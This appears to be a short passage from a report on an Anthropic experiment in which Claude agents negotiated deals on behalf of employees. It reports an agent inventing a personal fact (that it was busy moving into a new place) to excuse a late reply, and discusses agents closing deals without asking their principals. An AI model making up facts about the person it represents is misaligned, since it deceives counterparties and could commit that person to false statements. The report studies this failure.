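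Agents sometimes invent facts about the person they represent. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one excused a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online instead of acting as someone's agent. The outing went ahead without harm, but in a contract, an agent that invents facts could commit the person it represents to a false statement.

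Anthropic let the agents close deals without approval for the experiment, but says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. Asking the principal first would have prevented the deal for the second snowboard. It would probably not have helped the owner of the bike, who would have seen an offer of $38 for something old and broken without knowing that another agent could get $65 for it.
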